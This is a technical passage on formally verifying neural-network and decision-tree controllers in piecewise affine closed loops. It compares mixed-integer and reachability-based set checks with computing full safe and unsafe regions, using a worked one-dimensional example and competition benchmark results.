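# Learned controllers in piecewise affine closed loops: checking a given initial set and computing the safe and unsafe regions

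## Piecewise affine closed loops and the questions asked of them

In control engineering, the physical system to be steered is called the plant. It might be a pendulum, a car's brakes or a walking robot. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with the input, determines what happens next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. A controller reads the state and selects the input, such as a motor torque. In a learned controller, the rule for selecting the input comes from training and is usually a neural network or a decision tree.

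Training does not guarantee that a controller will succeed from any particular starting state. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, pointed out that a network may drive the plant to its target from one state and fail from another very close to it, and that the analysis is hard because the same network acts at every time step. They studied piecewise affine systems, for which exact analysis is at least conceivable. The state space of such a system is divided into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the next state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant.

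One can ask whether every state in a chosen set is safe, which is a yes-or-no question, or ask for a map of all the states from which the controller succeeds and all those from which it fails. The yes-or-no question is usually answered with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sadraddini and colleagues held that this technique cannot produce the map.

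### The closed loop

In each discrete time step, the network computes an input u from the current state x, and the plant then computes the new state x′ from x and u (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024, *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*). The closed loop is the map from x to x′ that combines the controller and the plant. It has no free input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

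The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state. The plant is x′ = 2x + u, so with no input the state doubles at every step. The controller sets u = −1.5x, but its motor limits u to [−0.6, 0.6], so u stays at 0.6 or −0.6 when −1.5x falls outside this range. The state must remain in the permitted set [−1, 1] and should reach the goal [−0.1, 0.1].

Two rectified linear units (ReLUs), the commonest building block of neural networks, are enough to build this controller. A ReLU outputs max(0, z): it passes a positive number on and turns a negative one into zero. The formula is

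u = 0.6 − max(0, 1.5x + 0.6) + max(0, 1.5x − 0.6).

Which units are active depends on x, and so does the formula for the closed loop:

| Piece of the permitted set | Active units | Input u | Closed loop x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.4 | neither | 0.6 | 2x + 0.6 |
| −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 | the first only | −1.5x | 0.5x |
| 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1 | both | −0.6 | 2x − 0.6 |

In the middle piece, the controller overcomes the plant's doubling, and the state halves at every step. In the outer pieces, the motor is at its limit and can only apply a constant push against that doubling.

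### Why networks and trees are piecewise affine

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as an interval on a line or a convex polygon in a plane. A function is piecewise affine (PWA) if its domain can be split into polytopes so that, on each one, the function is a linear map plus a constant.

A ReLU network of any size has this property, for the same reason as the two-unit example. The first layer computes max(0, W₁x + b₁), where W₁ is a matrix of weights and b₁ is a vector. If we fix which of its units are active, each active unit outputs its row of W₁x + b₁ and each inactive unit outputs zero, so the layer is affine. The second layer then receives an affine function of x, so fixing its active units makes its output affine too, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Fixing whether a unit is active also imposes one linear inequality on x,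 since a unit is active only where its input is positive. Together, these inequalities define the set of states that have this activation pattern, which is a polytope within a bounded permitted set.

Decision trees give piecewise affine controllers more directly. In the trees that Sadraddini and colleagues analysed, each internal node compares one coordinate of the state with a threshold, and each leaf holds a fixed input. Each path from the root to a leaf is a sequence of these comparisons, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box on which the controller is constant. Unlike the output of a ReLU network, which is always continuous, a tree's output generally jumps at the edge of a box.

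Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, converted ReLU networks that choose among a few discrete actions into decision trees that compute exactly the same function. These trees compare weighted sums of all the coordinates with a threshold, so their boundaries can run at an angle to the axes. Verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster on one standard control benchmark, in which a car must climb out of a valley, and twice as fast on another, in which a cart must balance a pole.

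Some conventional controllers are also PWA. Model predictive control plans the next few inputs by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from the fact that the resulting control law is PWA for a linear plant, so a ReLU network is a natural substitute for it.

### PWA plants, and putting the two together

The plant has to be PWA too. Contact between solid bodies tends to produce such models, and *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) lists legged robots, skidding ground vehicles and robotic manipulation among their uses. The test case of Sadraddini and colleagues is a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω that balances upright beside a springy wall. Its model has two affine pieces. Away from the wall, one time step gives θ′ = θ + 0.01ω and ω′ = 0.1θ + ω + 0.01u.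 When θ exceeds 0.1, the pendulum presses on the wall and the velocity formula becomes ω′ = −9.9θ + ω + 0.01u + 1.

Suppose now that on some polytope the controller follows u = Kx + k, and that the plant follows x′ = Ax + Bu + c. Substituting the controller into the plant gives

x′ = (A + BK)x + (Bk + c),

which is again affine. In the middle piece of the one-dimensional example, A = 2, B = 1 and K = −1.5, and the sum is the 0.5x of the table.

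This formula holds on the states where both the controller's piece and the plant's piece apply. For the pendulum, these states are the intersection of the controller's polytope with one side of the line θ = 0.1. In the general model set out in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), the plant's pieces are polytopes in state and input together, so x must lie in the controller's polytope and the pair (x, Kx + k) must lie in the plant's piece. Since Kx + k is affine in x, these conditions are still linear inequalities on x. They define an affine cell, a polytope on which the closed loop follows a single affine formula.

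García Soto and Prabhakar (2025) use essentially the same rule in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation* to compose any two PWA functions. Their algorithm constructs the inequalities and the product formula for each pair of pieces and discards the pairs whose inequalities have no solution. Applying the rule layer by layer turns a whole network into a list of polytopes and formulas.

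### How many cells there are

The length of that list largely determines what is feasible. Each unit is either active or not, so a network with N units has at most 2^N activation patterns. The number of cells in the closed loop is at most the number of pieces in the controller times the number in the plant. A tree controller has one piece per leaf, and the number of leaves is usually manageable.

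For networks in low dimension, 2^N greatly overestimates the number of patterns that occur. The two units in the example allow four patterns, but only three occur, because no x is both below −0.4 and above 0.4. Each unit in a single hidden layer contributes one hyperplane (a point on a line, a line in a plane), and N hyperplanes in general position cut n-dimensional space into 1 + N + … + C(N, n) pieces, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n of the N. For N much larger than n, this is about Nⁿ/n!.

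Deeper networks can exceed that figure, since a unit in a later layer switches along a bent surface that may cross the others many times. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that networks with random weights, as at the start of training, typically do not. Under mild conditions, their expected number of patterns per unit of volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T is a constant that does not grow with N. This is because a unit creates many pieces only if it switches on and off repeatedly as x moves, which requires large or finely coordinated gradients, and random weights rarely produce these. It has not been proved that training preserves this bound. In the paper's experiments on images of handwritten digits, though, the number of patterns in a two-dimensional slice began near N²/2 and changed little over 20 passes through the data.

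Networks trained for control look similar. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted the pieces that simulated robots crossed as they moved, for 18 network shapes of 32 to 192 units. The density of pieces was roughly proportional to the number of units, and on the task they report in detail, training raised the number of crossings along a fixed path by only about half. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found that the count can even fall as the training task gets harder, though they tested this by giving small networks more randomly labelled points to fit, which is quite different from a control problem.

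So Nⁿ, which Vincent and Schwager (2022) adopt as a rule of thumb in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, is a better guide to the number of pieces than 2^N. One of their random networks with two inputs and 20 units has 166 pieces, while 20² is 400 and 2²⁰ is about a million. Nⁿ is still only a guide, because García Soto and Prabhakar found no relation between size and number of pieces in the random networks they generated. Of two five-layer networks with at most seven units per layer, one had 10 pieces and the other 12,787. Vincent and Schwager note that a few hundred units can yield between 100,000 and a million pieces, and that no known method predicts the number accurately without listing them all. The largest closed loop they analysed, an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, has about 100,000 pieces.

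Nⁿ/n! grows quickly with the dimension n because n is in the exponent. With 200 units, it is 20,000 for two state variables and about 8 × 10¹⁸ for twelve, which is vastly less than 2²⁰⁰ but still far too many to list.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact counting is #P-hard for a single hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory fails. The formula above assumes hyperplanes in general position, which the hard cases violate. Stargalla et al. also found six incompatible definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, which give between three and seven regions for the same six-unit network. Here, an affine cell corresponds to a fixed activation pattern, so every cell is convex, but two neighbouring cells may share the same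 affine formula.

A network can have very many cells, but Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, a cell has at most 2n neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network. This bound matters for any algorithm that explores the state space by stepping from one cell to the next.

### Safe, unsafe and trapped states

A reach-avoid specification requires the state to reach a goal region without first leaving the permitted set. The goal is normally a region already shown to be safe by other means. For the pendulum, it is a small box around the upright position, from which a classical linear controller provably stabilizes the pendulum. The specification therefore doesn't cover what happens after arrival, and a starting state is classified by whichever happens first, reaching the goal or leaving the permitted set.

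This divides the permitted set into three parts. The safe region contains all states from which the closed loop reaches the goal in finitely many steps without leaving the permitted set. The unsafe region contains those from which it leaves the permitted set in finitely many steps. From the remaining states, called trapped states, the closed loop stays in the permitted set forever without reaching the goal. Sadraddini and colleagues observe that the trapped states form an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. If a trapped state had a safe or unsafe successor, it would itself be safe or unsafe.

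In the one-dimensional example, all three can be worked out by hand. In the right-hand piece the closed loop is x′ = 2x − 0.6, which can be rewritten as x′ − 0.6 = 2(x − 0.6), so the distance from 0.6 doubles at every step. A state just above 0.6 moves up until it passes 1. For example, a trajectory starting at 0.7 continues to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4. A state just below 0.6 moves down until it enters the middle piece, where halving takes it to the goal. A trajectory starting at 0.5 continues to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At exactly 0.6 the push and the doubling cancel, so the state stays there. The left side is the mirror image. The states with |x| < 0.6 are therefore safe, those with 0.6 < |x| ≤ 1 are unsafe, and the two points 0.6 and −0.6 are trapped.

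The closer a safe state is to 0.6, the longer it takes to reach the goal. It takes three steps from 0.5 and seven from 0.59, and no fixed number of steps is enough for the whole safe region. Every analysis has a horizon, the number of steps it covers, and an analysis with a horizon of five steps leaves 0.59 unclassified. A state is unclassified when the algorithm has not yet determined whether it is safe, unsafe or trapped, which are properties of the closed loop itself.

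### A point, a set, or the whole region

The easiest question is whether one given state is safe. We can answer it by simulation, applying the closed loop repeatedly until the state enters the goal or leaves the permitted set. Each step takes little computation and needs no list of cells, since it only evaluates the network at one point. The simulation ends for every safe or unsafe state, but for a trapped state it continues without a verdict unless someone notices that the trajectory repeats.

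Simulation cannot check every state in an interval, though, because there are infinitely many. A set check decides whether every state in a given initial set meets the specification. In the example, the answer is yes for [−0.5, 0.5] and no for [0.3, 0.7]. Three quarters of the second interval is safe, but the answer does not show which part. Schilling and Zimmermann state a narrower version of the problem, which is to decide whether the closed loop can reach a given set of bad states from some state in a given initial set in finitely many steps. No state in [−0.6, 0.6] ever leaves the permitted set, so the interval passes a test for avoiding bad states, but it fails the reach-avoid specification because its two endpoints never reach the target.

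*On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) reports that, with a bound on time, the point-to-point problem for PWA maps can be solved in polynomial time, but the versions that start from a region instead of a point are NP-complete or coNP-complete in two or more dimensions. Without a bound on time, no algorithm can settle every case, even from a single starting state.

The most ambitious task is to compute the safe and unsafe regions themselves, which in the example are the interval (−0.6, 0.6) and the two pieces outside it. This requires no initial set. Once the safe region is known, any set check can be settled by testing whether the initial set lies inside it. A successful set check, however, shows only that one particular set lies within the safe region, not how far the region extends beyond that set. An intermediate option is to compute an inner approximation,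 which is certain to lie within the true region, and an outer approximation, which is certain to contain it. In the example, [−0.5, 0.5] could be the inner approximation of the safe region and [−0.7, 0.7] the outer one, leaving only the states between them in doubt.

### From the model to the real plant

All of these answers apply to a model, and real plants are seldom exactly PWA. A pendulum's gravity term is a sine, friction is hard to model accurately, and the state passes through intermediate values between time steps. Sadraddini and colleagues reply that a PWA model can usually approximate such a plant closely, at least locally. That is plausible, but a guarantee for the plant requires a bound on the approximation error.

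In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) fit a ReLU network to a plant's known equations. They divide the domain into boxes, bound the plant on each box by a linear formula plus an error term, and use a network verifier to prove that the network and the plant never differ by more than some ε. Every trajectory of the plant is then also a trajectory of the network with a disturbance of at most ε added at each step, so any property that holds for the network under all such disturbances also holds for the plant.

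If a disturbance in the one-dimensional example can make the true next state differ from the model's by up to 0.02, the states with |x| < 0.58 are certainly safe and those with |x| > 0.62 are certainly unsafe. Between them, the trapped point widens into a band of states whose outcome depends on the disturbance. At an error of 0.05, arrival at the goal is no longer guaranteed. With a steady disturbance of that size, the middle piece becomes x′ = 0.5x + 0.05, and a state that starts above 0.1 approaches the edge of the goal but never reaches it.

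When the plant's equations are unknown, the bound has to come from measurements. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) add uncertainty to a model until its predicted set of behaviours encloses the recorded ones. They did this for a car's brake system on a test bench. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) cites a theorem that safety properties carry over from the model to the plant if and only if the predicted set encloses every possible behaviour of the plant. Measurements cover only finitely many behaviours, so Lützow and colleagues obtain a statistical guarantee.

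## The case for checking a given initial set

A requirement for a controller usually specifies the conditions in which it has to work. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a typical requirement for cruise control, in which two cars start within stated ranges of position and speed, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the gap must stay above a safe distance for the next five seconds. A proof for the stated set is enough to show that the controller meets this requirement. A map of all safe states would mostly cover situations outside it, such as driving at twice the speed.

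A set check also only has to follow the trajectories that begin in the initial set, and it can ignore every cell that they never enter. This matters most in high dimension, where there are far too many cells to list. One of the problems in the same report is a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller of 192 units, and the program CORA proved its initial set safe in 33 seconds. (The units are smooth sigmoids, so this network has no affine cells itself, but a ReLU controller of the same size would.)

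If the controller fails from some state in the initial set, the check can return such a state and its trajectory as a counterexample. An engineer can replay the trajectory, look for the cause of the failure and retrain the controller on similar starting states.

### Unrolling the loop into a mixed-integer program

Mixed-integer programming checks the initial set by searching for a counterexample, which is a state in the set whose trajectory violates the specification within T steps. If there is none, the whole set is safe over that horizon. The program has a variable for each state x₀, …, x_T and for each unit of the controller at each step, since the same network acts T times. Linear inequalities keep x₀ in the initial set. Linear equations connect each state to its successor and each layer of the controller to the next, except for the ReLUs, which are the only nonlinear part of the controller.

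Suppose that a unit receives s and outputs z = max(0, s), and that s always lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. One binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the inequality z ≤ uδ becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0, which means the unit is inactive. With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ s, so z = s, and z ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0, which means the unit is active. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that the encoding is exact whenever the bounds l and u are valid. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) notes that such bounds are guaranteed to exist only if every input has a limited range, as it does when the initial set is bounded.

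A controller with N units therefore needs at most NT binaries over T steps. A plant with two pieces, such as the pendulum beside the wall, adds one more per step. With 100 units and 20 steps, the controller needs at most 2,000 binaries and the plant needs 20. Encoding the violation may take a few more, because being outside the permitted set means being above one limit or below another. Running the solver once for each limit avoids these extra binaries.

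To avoid trying all 2^2020 combinations, the solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this looser program has no violating solution, the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks one δ, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats this in each branch, discarding a branch as soon as its linear program has no solution. Standard solvers continue to the global optimum, so the result is a rigorous guarantee, as *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes.

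Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used an early version of the encoding, with one large constant M in place of the separate bounds. They proved that a network maps some input in a given set to an output in a given set if and only if the corresponding program has a solution. They tested the method on a pole-balancing controller with 48 ReLUs and showed that, throughout a range of states in which the pole leans by 4 to 5 degrees, the network's output strongly favours the push that rights it. This result covers a single decision of the controller and leaves out the plant. *OVERT* (2021) encodes the whole closed loop, and handles nonlinear plants by enclosing their equations between piecewise linear bounds.

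#### The one-dimensional example

For the initial set [0.3, 0.5] and a horizon of three steps, the two units could need six binaries, but the bounds remove five. At the first step, one unit's input, 1.5x + 0.6, lies between 1.05 and 1.35, so that unit is certainly active. The other unit's input, 1.5x − 0.6, lies between −0.15 and 0.15, so that unit keeps its binary. The next state is x₁ = 0.5x₀ + z, where z is the second unit's output, and it lies between 0.15 and 0.4. From there the state stays in the middle piece, where neither unit switches.

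That leaves two cases:

- With δ = 0, x₀ is at most 0.4 and x₃ = x₀/8, which is at most 0.05.
- With δ = 1, x₀ is at least 0.4 and x₃ = 0.5x₀ − 0.15, which is at most 0.1.

Since x₃ is also positive in both cases, every trajectory is in the goal [−0.1, 0.1] after three steps, and all of [0.3, 0.5] is safe.

For [0.5, 0.7], a solver that maximises x₃ returns the starting state 0.7, whose trajectory leaves the permitted set at the third step. The check therefore fails, with 0.7 as the counterexample. This result does not show that the lower half of the interval is safe, so advocates of computing whole regions complain that a yes-or-no answer gives too little information.

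#### Rounding errors and certificates

Solvers work with rounded numbers, and rounding error can make them wrongly report that no counterexample exists. Lomuscio and Maganti guard against this by allowing a little slack in the equations between layers. Their solver minimises the total slack and accepts a solution if that total is below a tolerance, normally 10⁻⁶. This makes the solver less likely to miss a real counterexample.

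Gokavarapu proposes that the solver should instead export a certificate for every branch it discards, which a separate program can check in exact fractions without relying on the solver. The certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers that combine the branch's inequalities into a contradiction. Suppose x₃ could reach 0.11 in the δ = 1 case above. Then 0.5x₀ − 0.15 ≥ 0.11, or −0.5x₀ ≤ −0.26. Adding half of x₀ ≤ 0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.01, which is false, so the multipliers 1 and ½ are the certificate.

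### Pushing the initial set forward

Forward reachability computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from the initial set in one step, then repeats this from the new set until the horizon. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state and the last one lies inside the goal, every starting state is safe.

For a PWA closed loop, the reachable set at each step can be computed exactly by cutting the current set along the cell boundaries and applying each cell's affine formula to its own part. The result is a union of polytopes, each of which may be cut again at the next step. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, worked out this procedure for ReLU controllers and found it computationally intractable over long intervals. They therefore replaced the union at each step with its convex hull,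 the smallest convex set containing it. This keeps a single polytope per step, but that polytope contains states the closed loop can never occupy.

In their example, the plant has two state variables and alternates between two linear modes on a fixed schedule, and the controller is a small random network. Starting from the square [−1, 1]², the computed sets stay clear of a forbidden square for five steps, so the system is safe over that period. Over ten steps, the computed sets overlap the forbidden square. None of 400 simulated trajectories enters it, but the method cannot rule out that some other trajectory does.

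The accuracy of the approximation depends heavily on how it treats the link between state and input. Suppose we bound the controller and the plant separately in the one-dimensional example. On [0.3, 0.5], the input u lies between −0.6 and −0.45 and 2x lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so their sum lies in [0, 0.55]. The true range is [0.15, 0.4]. The computed interval is too wide because the separate bounds allow the largest x to occur with the largest u, although u is largest where x is smallest. Repeating the step gives [−0.6, 1.1], which extends beyond the permitted set, even though every state in the initial set is safe and the true range by then is [0.075, 0.2].

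Keeping the bounds as functions of x₀ avoids this. The output z of the unit that may switch lies between 0 and the straight line 0.5(s + 0.15), where s is the unit's input. Hence x₁ lies between 0.5x₀ and 1.25x₀ − 0.225, which gives exactly [0.15, 0.4] over the initial set. Halving the state twice then brings it into the goal, so the proof needs no binary variables.

Current tools use richer versions of the same idea. CORA represents sets by polynomial zonotopes, shapes with curved boundaries that depend on shared parameters. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials plus an error interval. If the result is still too loose, both can divide the initial set into smaller boxes and analyze each separately. With four pieces per variable, the number of boxes grows from 16 in two dimensions to 4,096 in six.

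*TTT* (2024) combines the two approaches. It uses mixed-integer programs to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable at a given step, which gives a box around the forward reachable set. Its refinement algorithm determines when to start from the previous box and when to encode several steps together, which is slower but gives a tighter box.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks and that propagating sets loses too much precision. Their method unrolls the loop, as a mixed-integer program does, but uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds on the whole unrolled system. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by fixing whether a unit is active or by dividing the range of a state variable at some step. They report significant improvements over the best existing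 tools.

### Safe, counterexample found, or unknown

A check can end in three ways. It may prove the initial set safe, it may find a counterexample, or it may stop without an answer. The methods differ in which of these they can return:

| Method | Can it prove "safe"? | Can it find a counterexample? | When is the result "unknown"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from sampled states | No | Yes | Every sample succeeds |
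| MILP on an exact PWA model | Yes | Yes | The solver runs out of time or memory |
| MILP with bounds in place of a nonlinear plant | Yes | Only if the trajectory also occurs in the original model | The trajectory exists only because of the bounds |
| Exact forward reachable sets | Yes | Yes | There are too many polytopes |
| Outer approximations of forward reachable sets | Yes | Usually only with the help of simulation | The sets touch a forbidden state or do not fit inside the goal |

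An outer approximation that touches a forbidden state usually proves nothing, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the closed loop never reaches. Tools that use such approximations therefore have a separate routine for finding failures. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, so that rounding errors cannot produce a false alarm. JuliaReach chooses a promising starting point and encloses its trajectory in the same way.

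Checking trajectories for only T steps does not always settle whether an initial set is safe. For a reach-avoid specification, a proof that all trajectories reach the goal within T steps is conclusive, since nothing after arrival counts. A trajectory that leaves the permitted set before reaching the goal proves that the initial set is unsafe. A trajectory that has done neither after T steps violates only the stricter requirement of arriving by then. In the one-dimensional example, the trajectory from 0.55 is at 0.2 after three steps and enters the goal one step later. A solver that looks for any trajectory outside the goal at step three could therefore return 0.55, even though it is a safe state. It is better to check separately whether a trajectory can leave the permitted set. If the specification only requires the system to avoid certain states, a proof over T steps does not cover step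 T + 1, and a guarantee for unlimited time needs a different kind of argument.

### Verisig

In *Verisig* (2019), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues were among the first to prove properties of complete closed loops with neural controllers. They worked with sigmoid and tanh units instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid σ satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so σ(x) is the value at time 1 of the solution to dg/dt = x·g(1 − g) that starts from g = 0.5 at time 0. Rewriting every layer this way turns the controller into a system of differential equations, so Flow*, an existing reachability program, can compute how sets evolve through the controller and the plant together.

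Ivanov and colleagues' main case was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must first reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car starts at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. By convention, a controller has solved the task if its average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. They set out to prove a stronger property, that the controller earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position in that range.

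The controller behaves very differently from different starting positions, which made the approximations too loose for the whole range, so Ivanov and colleagues divided it into 13 intervals. Verisig proved the property for 12 of these, or 95% of the range, in about three hours in total, but failed on [−0.6, −0.59]. The failed proof did not provide a counterexample, but Ivanov and colleagues then found that a start at −0.6 earns a reward of only 88, and suggested retraining with more starts from that interval. The example supports checking a whole initial set, because the controller's average reward would have counted as solving the task, while dividing the set showed where the controller performed poorly.

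In a second case, they proved that a quadrotor never strays more than 0.32 metres from its planned path if it starts anywhere in a square with sides of 0.1 metres. They divided the square into 16 parts, and checking each part took between 11 and 59 minutes.

They also compared Verisig with a mixed-integer encoding that approximates the sigmoid by linear pieces. In tests on single networks, the mixed-integer encoding was faster when the network was small or shallow, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Unrolling a closed loop over T steps makes the network T times as deep, so long horizons probably slow the mixed-integer encoding in the same way.

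### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared problems. In 2026, the category for neural network controllers had four participating tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. Sasaki and colleagues report these results. Times are in seconds, and a dash means a tool reported no result.

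| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe, 3.2 | safe, 2.9 | safe, 0.1 | safe, 0.5 |
| TORA (cart on a spring), ReLU controller | safe, 9.0 | safe, 2.9 | – | safe, 66 |
| TORA, tanh controller | safe, 2.4 | safe, 5.9 | safe, 0.04 | safe, 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | safe, 4.7 | safe, 7.1 | safe, 0.04 | safe, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | safe, 8.0 | safe, 10.5 | – | safe, 7.1 |
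| Aircraft collision avoidance, middle acceleration (4 cases) | 2 safe, 2 violated | 2 safe, 2 violated | – | 2 safe, 2 violated |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, worst acceleration (4 cases) | 1 safe, 3 violated | 1 safe, 3 violated | – | – |
| Single pendulum | safe, 4.1 | safe, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | safe, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 | safe, 67 | – | safe, 825 |
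| Double pendulum, more robust controller | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | safe, 5.2 | safe, 3.2 | violated, 0.9 | safe, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | safe, 33 | safe, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard controller | safe, 412 | safe, 135 | – | unknown |
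| Navigation, robust controller | safe, 2.3 | safe, 22 | safe, 33 | safe, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | safe on a smaller initial set, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

(The cart-pole result for CROWN-Reach appears in the report under the name "Balancing", which is presumably the same problem.)

CORA settled 21 of its 23 cases, one of them on a reduced initial set. The tools contradict each other only where immrax is involved, and it analyses a slightly different closed loop, in which the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Its result for attitude control is also unclear, since the results table lists a violation while the accompanying text reports a proof. CORA could not decide a double pendulum case that two other tools proved safe, so an "unknown" result is little evidence about the closed loop itself.

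The counterexamples are easy to interpret. For the airplane, JuliaReach started from the largest value of every uncertain variable and found a violation within seven control periods. For the more robust double-pendulum controller, CROWN-Reach started with both angles and both angular velocities at 1.3, which is a corner of the initial set.

In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware a year earlier. All four tools also took part that year, and their verdicts matched those of 2026 in every case. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the TORA problem with the ReLU controller. A fifth tool, NNV, settled 15 cases in 2025 but was absent in 2026. It had to divide a two-dimensional initial set into 1,400 regions to prove the single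 pendulum safe.

Training can reduce verification time more than a year of work on the tools. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one's training used whole sets of states instead of individual points. CORA took 412 seconds on the standard controller and 2.3 seconds on the robust one, about 180 times less. Someone who knows in advance which set they must check can therefore train a controller that is easier to verify.

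Most of these plants are nonlinear, so few of the results apply directly to PWA closed loops. The collision-avoidance problem is the closest to a PWA closed loop. Nine ReLU networks, each with 100 hidden units, choose the advice to the pilot, and once the pilot's acceleration is fixed, the aircraft follow linear equations in one-second steps. Every tool in 2026 settled every case of this problem in less than half a second. But each case varies only the relative altitude, over a range of four feet, and covers ten steps.

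*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also includes a PWA plant, a small ReLU network that replaces the equations of a two-dimensional quadrotor. The task is to certify stability on given rings of states using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must decrease along every trajectory.

The initial sets are also small. For the TORA problem with the ReLU controller, the initial set is a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.1, and the permitted set is a box with sides of 4. The initial set makes up about 4 parts in 10 million of the permitted volume, and JuliaReach still had to divide it into 240 boxes. CORA proved the cart-pole safe only after shrinking each side of the initial set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor safe on the full initial set, but it succeeded when each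 of the six varying sides was a hundred times shorter, which covers a trillionth of the required volume.

These sets may be enough for a particular requirement, but the results don't show that the tools could handle a broad range of operating conditions. Spacecraft docking has one of the broader initial sets, with positions that vary by 36 units in each direction, and no tool proved it safe in either year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit. The size of the initial set seems to matter too, because JuliaReach succeeded under the same speed limit once it halved the range of initial velocities.

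## The case for computing the safe and unsafe regions

A set check requires choosing an initial set. If the set is slightly too large, the check fails, and if it is too small, the proof leaves out states from which the controller works. Sadraddini and colleagues argue that this limits the use of set checks in robot control, where the safe states often form a complicated shape and counterexamples are common. Almost any simple box then contains a few states from which the controller fails, so we learn little from a failed check. They therefore want to compute the safe and unsafe regions instead.

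In the one-dimensional example, an engineer could find the edge of the safe region by checking a few intervals instead of computing the regions, because the edge is a single number. The interval [0, 0.5] passes, [0, 0.7] fails, and halving the gap a few times locates the edge near 0.6. In two dimensions the edge is a curve, possibly in several separate parts, and a few yes-or-no answers cannot describe it.

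### Handing over to another controller

A designer who knows controller A's safe region can use A there and a different controller elsewhere. Suppose controller B brings every state in some part of A's unsafe region into A's safe region without leaving the permitted set. Switching from B to A when the state enters A's safe region then meets the specification from all of those states. Sadraddini and colleagues suggest training controllers in this way, each to handle states from which the previous one fails, but leave this to future work.

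For example, let A be a version of the one-dimensional controller that limits its input to [−0.3, 0.3]. Its outer pieces are x′ = 2x ± 0.3, so its safe region ends at 0.3 instead of 0.6. The original controller can act as B, because it brings |x| below 0.3 from every state with |x| < 0.6, and the system can then switch to A.

Beyond 0.6, no controller can keep the state safe, because the motor is already pushing as hard as it can and any other input would move the state outwards even faster. The states that no permitted input can keep safe are called the losing set. This set depends only on the plant and its limits, whereas the unsafe region also depends on the controller. For the original controller the two are identical, so better training could not shrink its unsafe region. The gentler controller also fails from all the states between 0.3 and 0.6, which the original controller keeps safe.

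### Regions in repair and training

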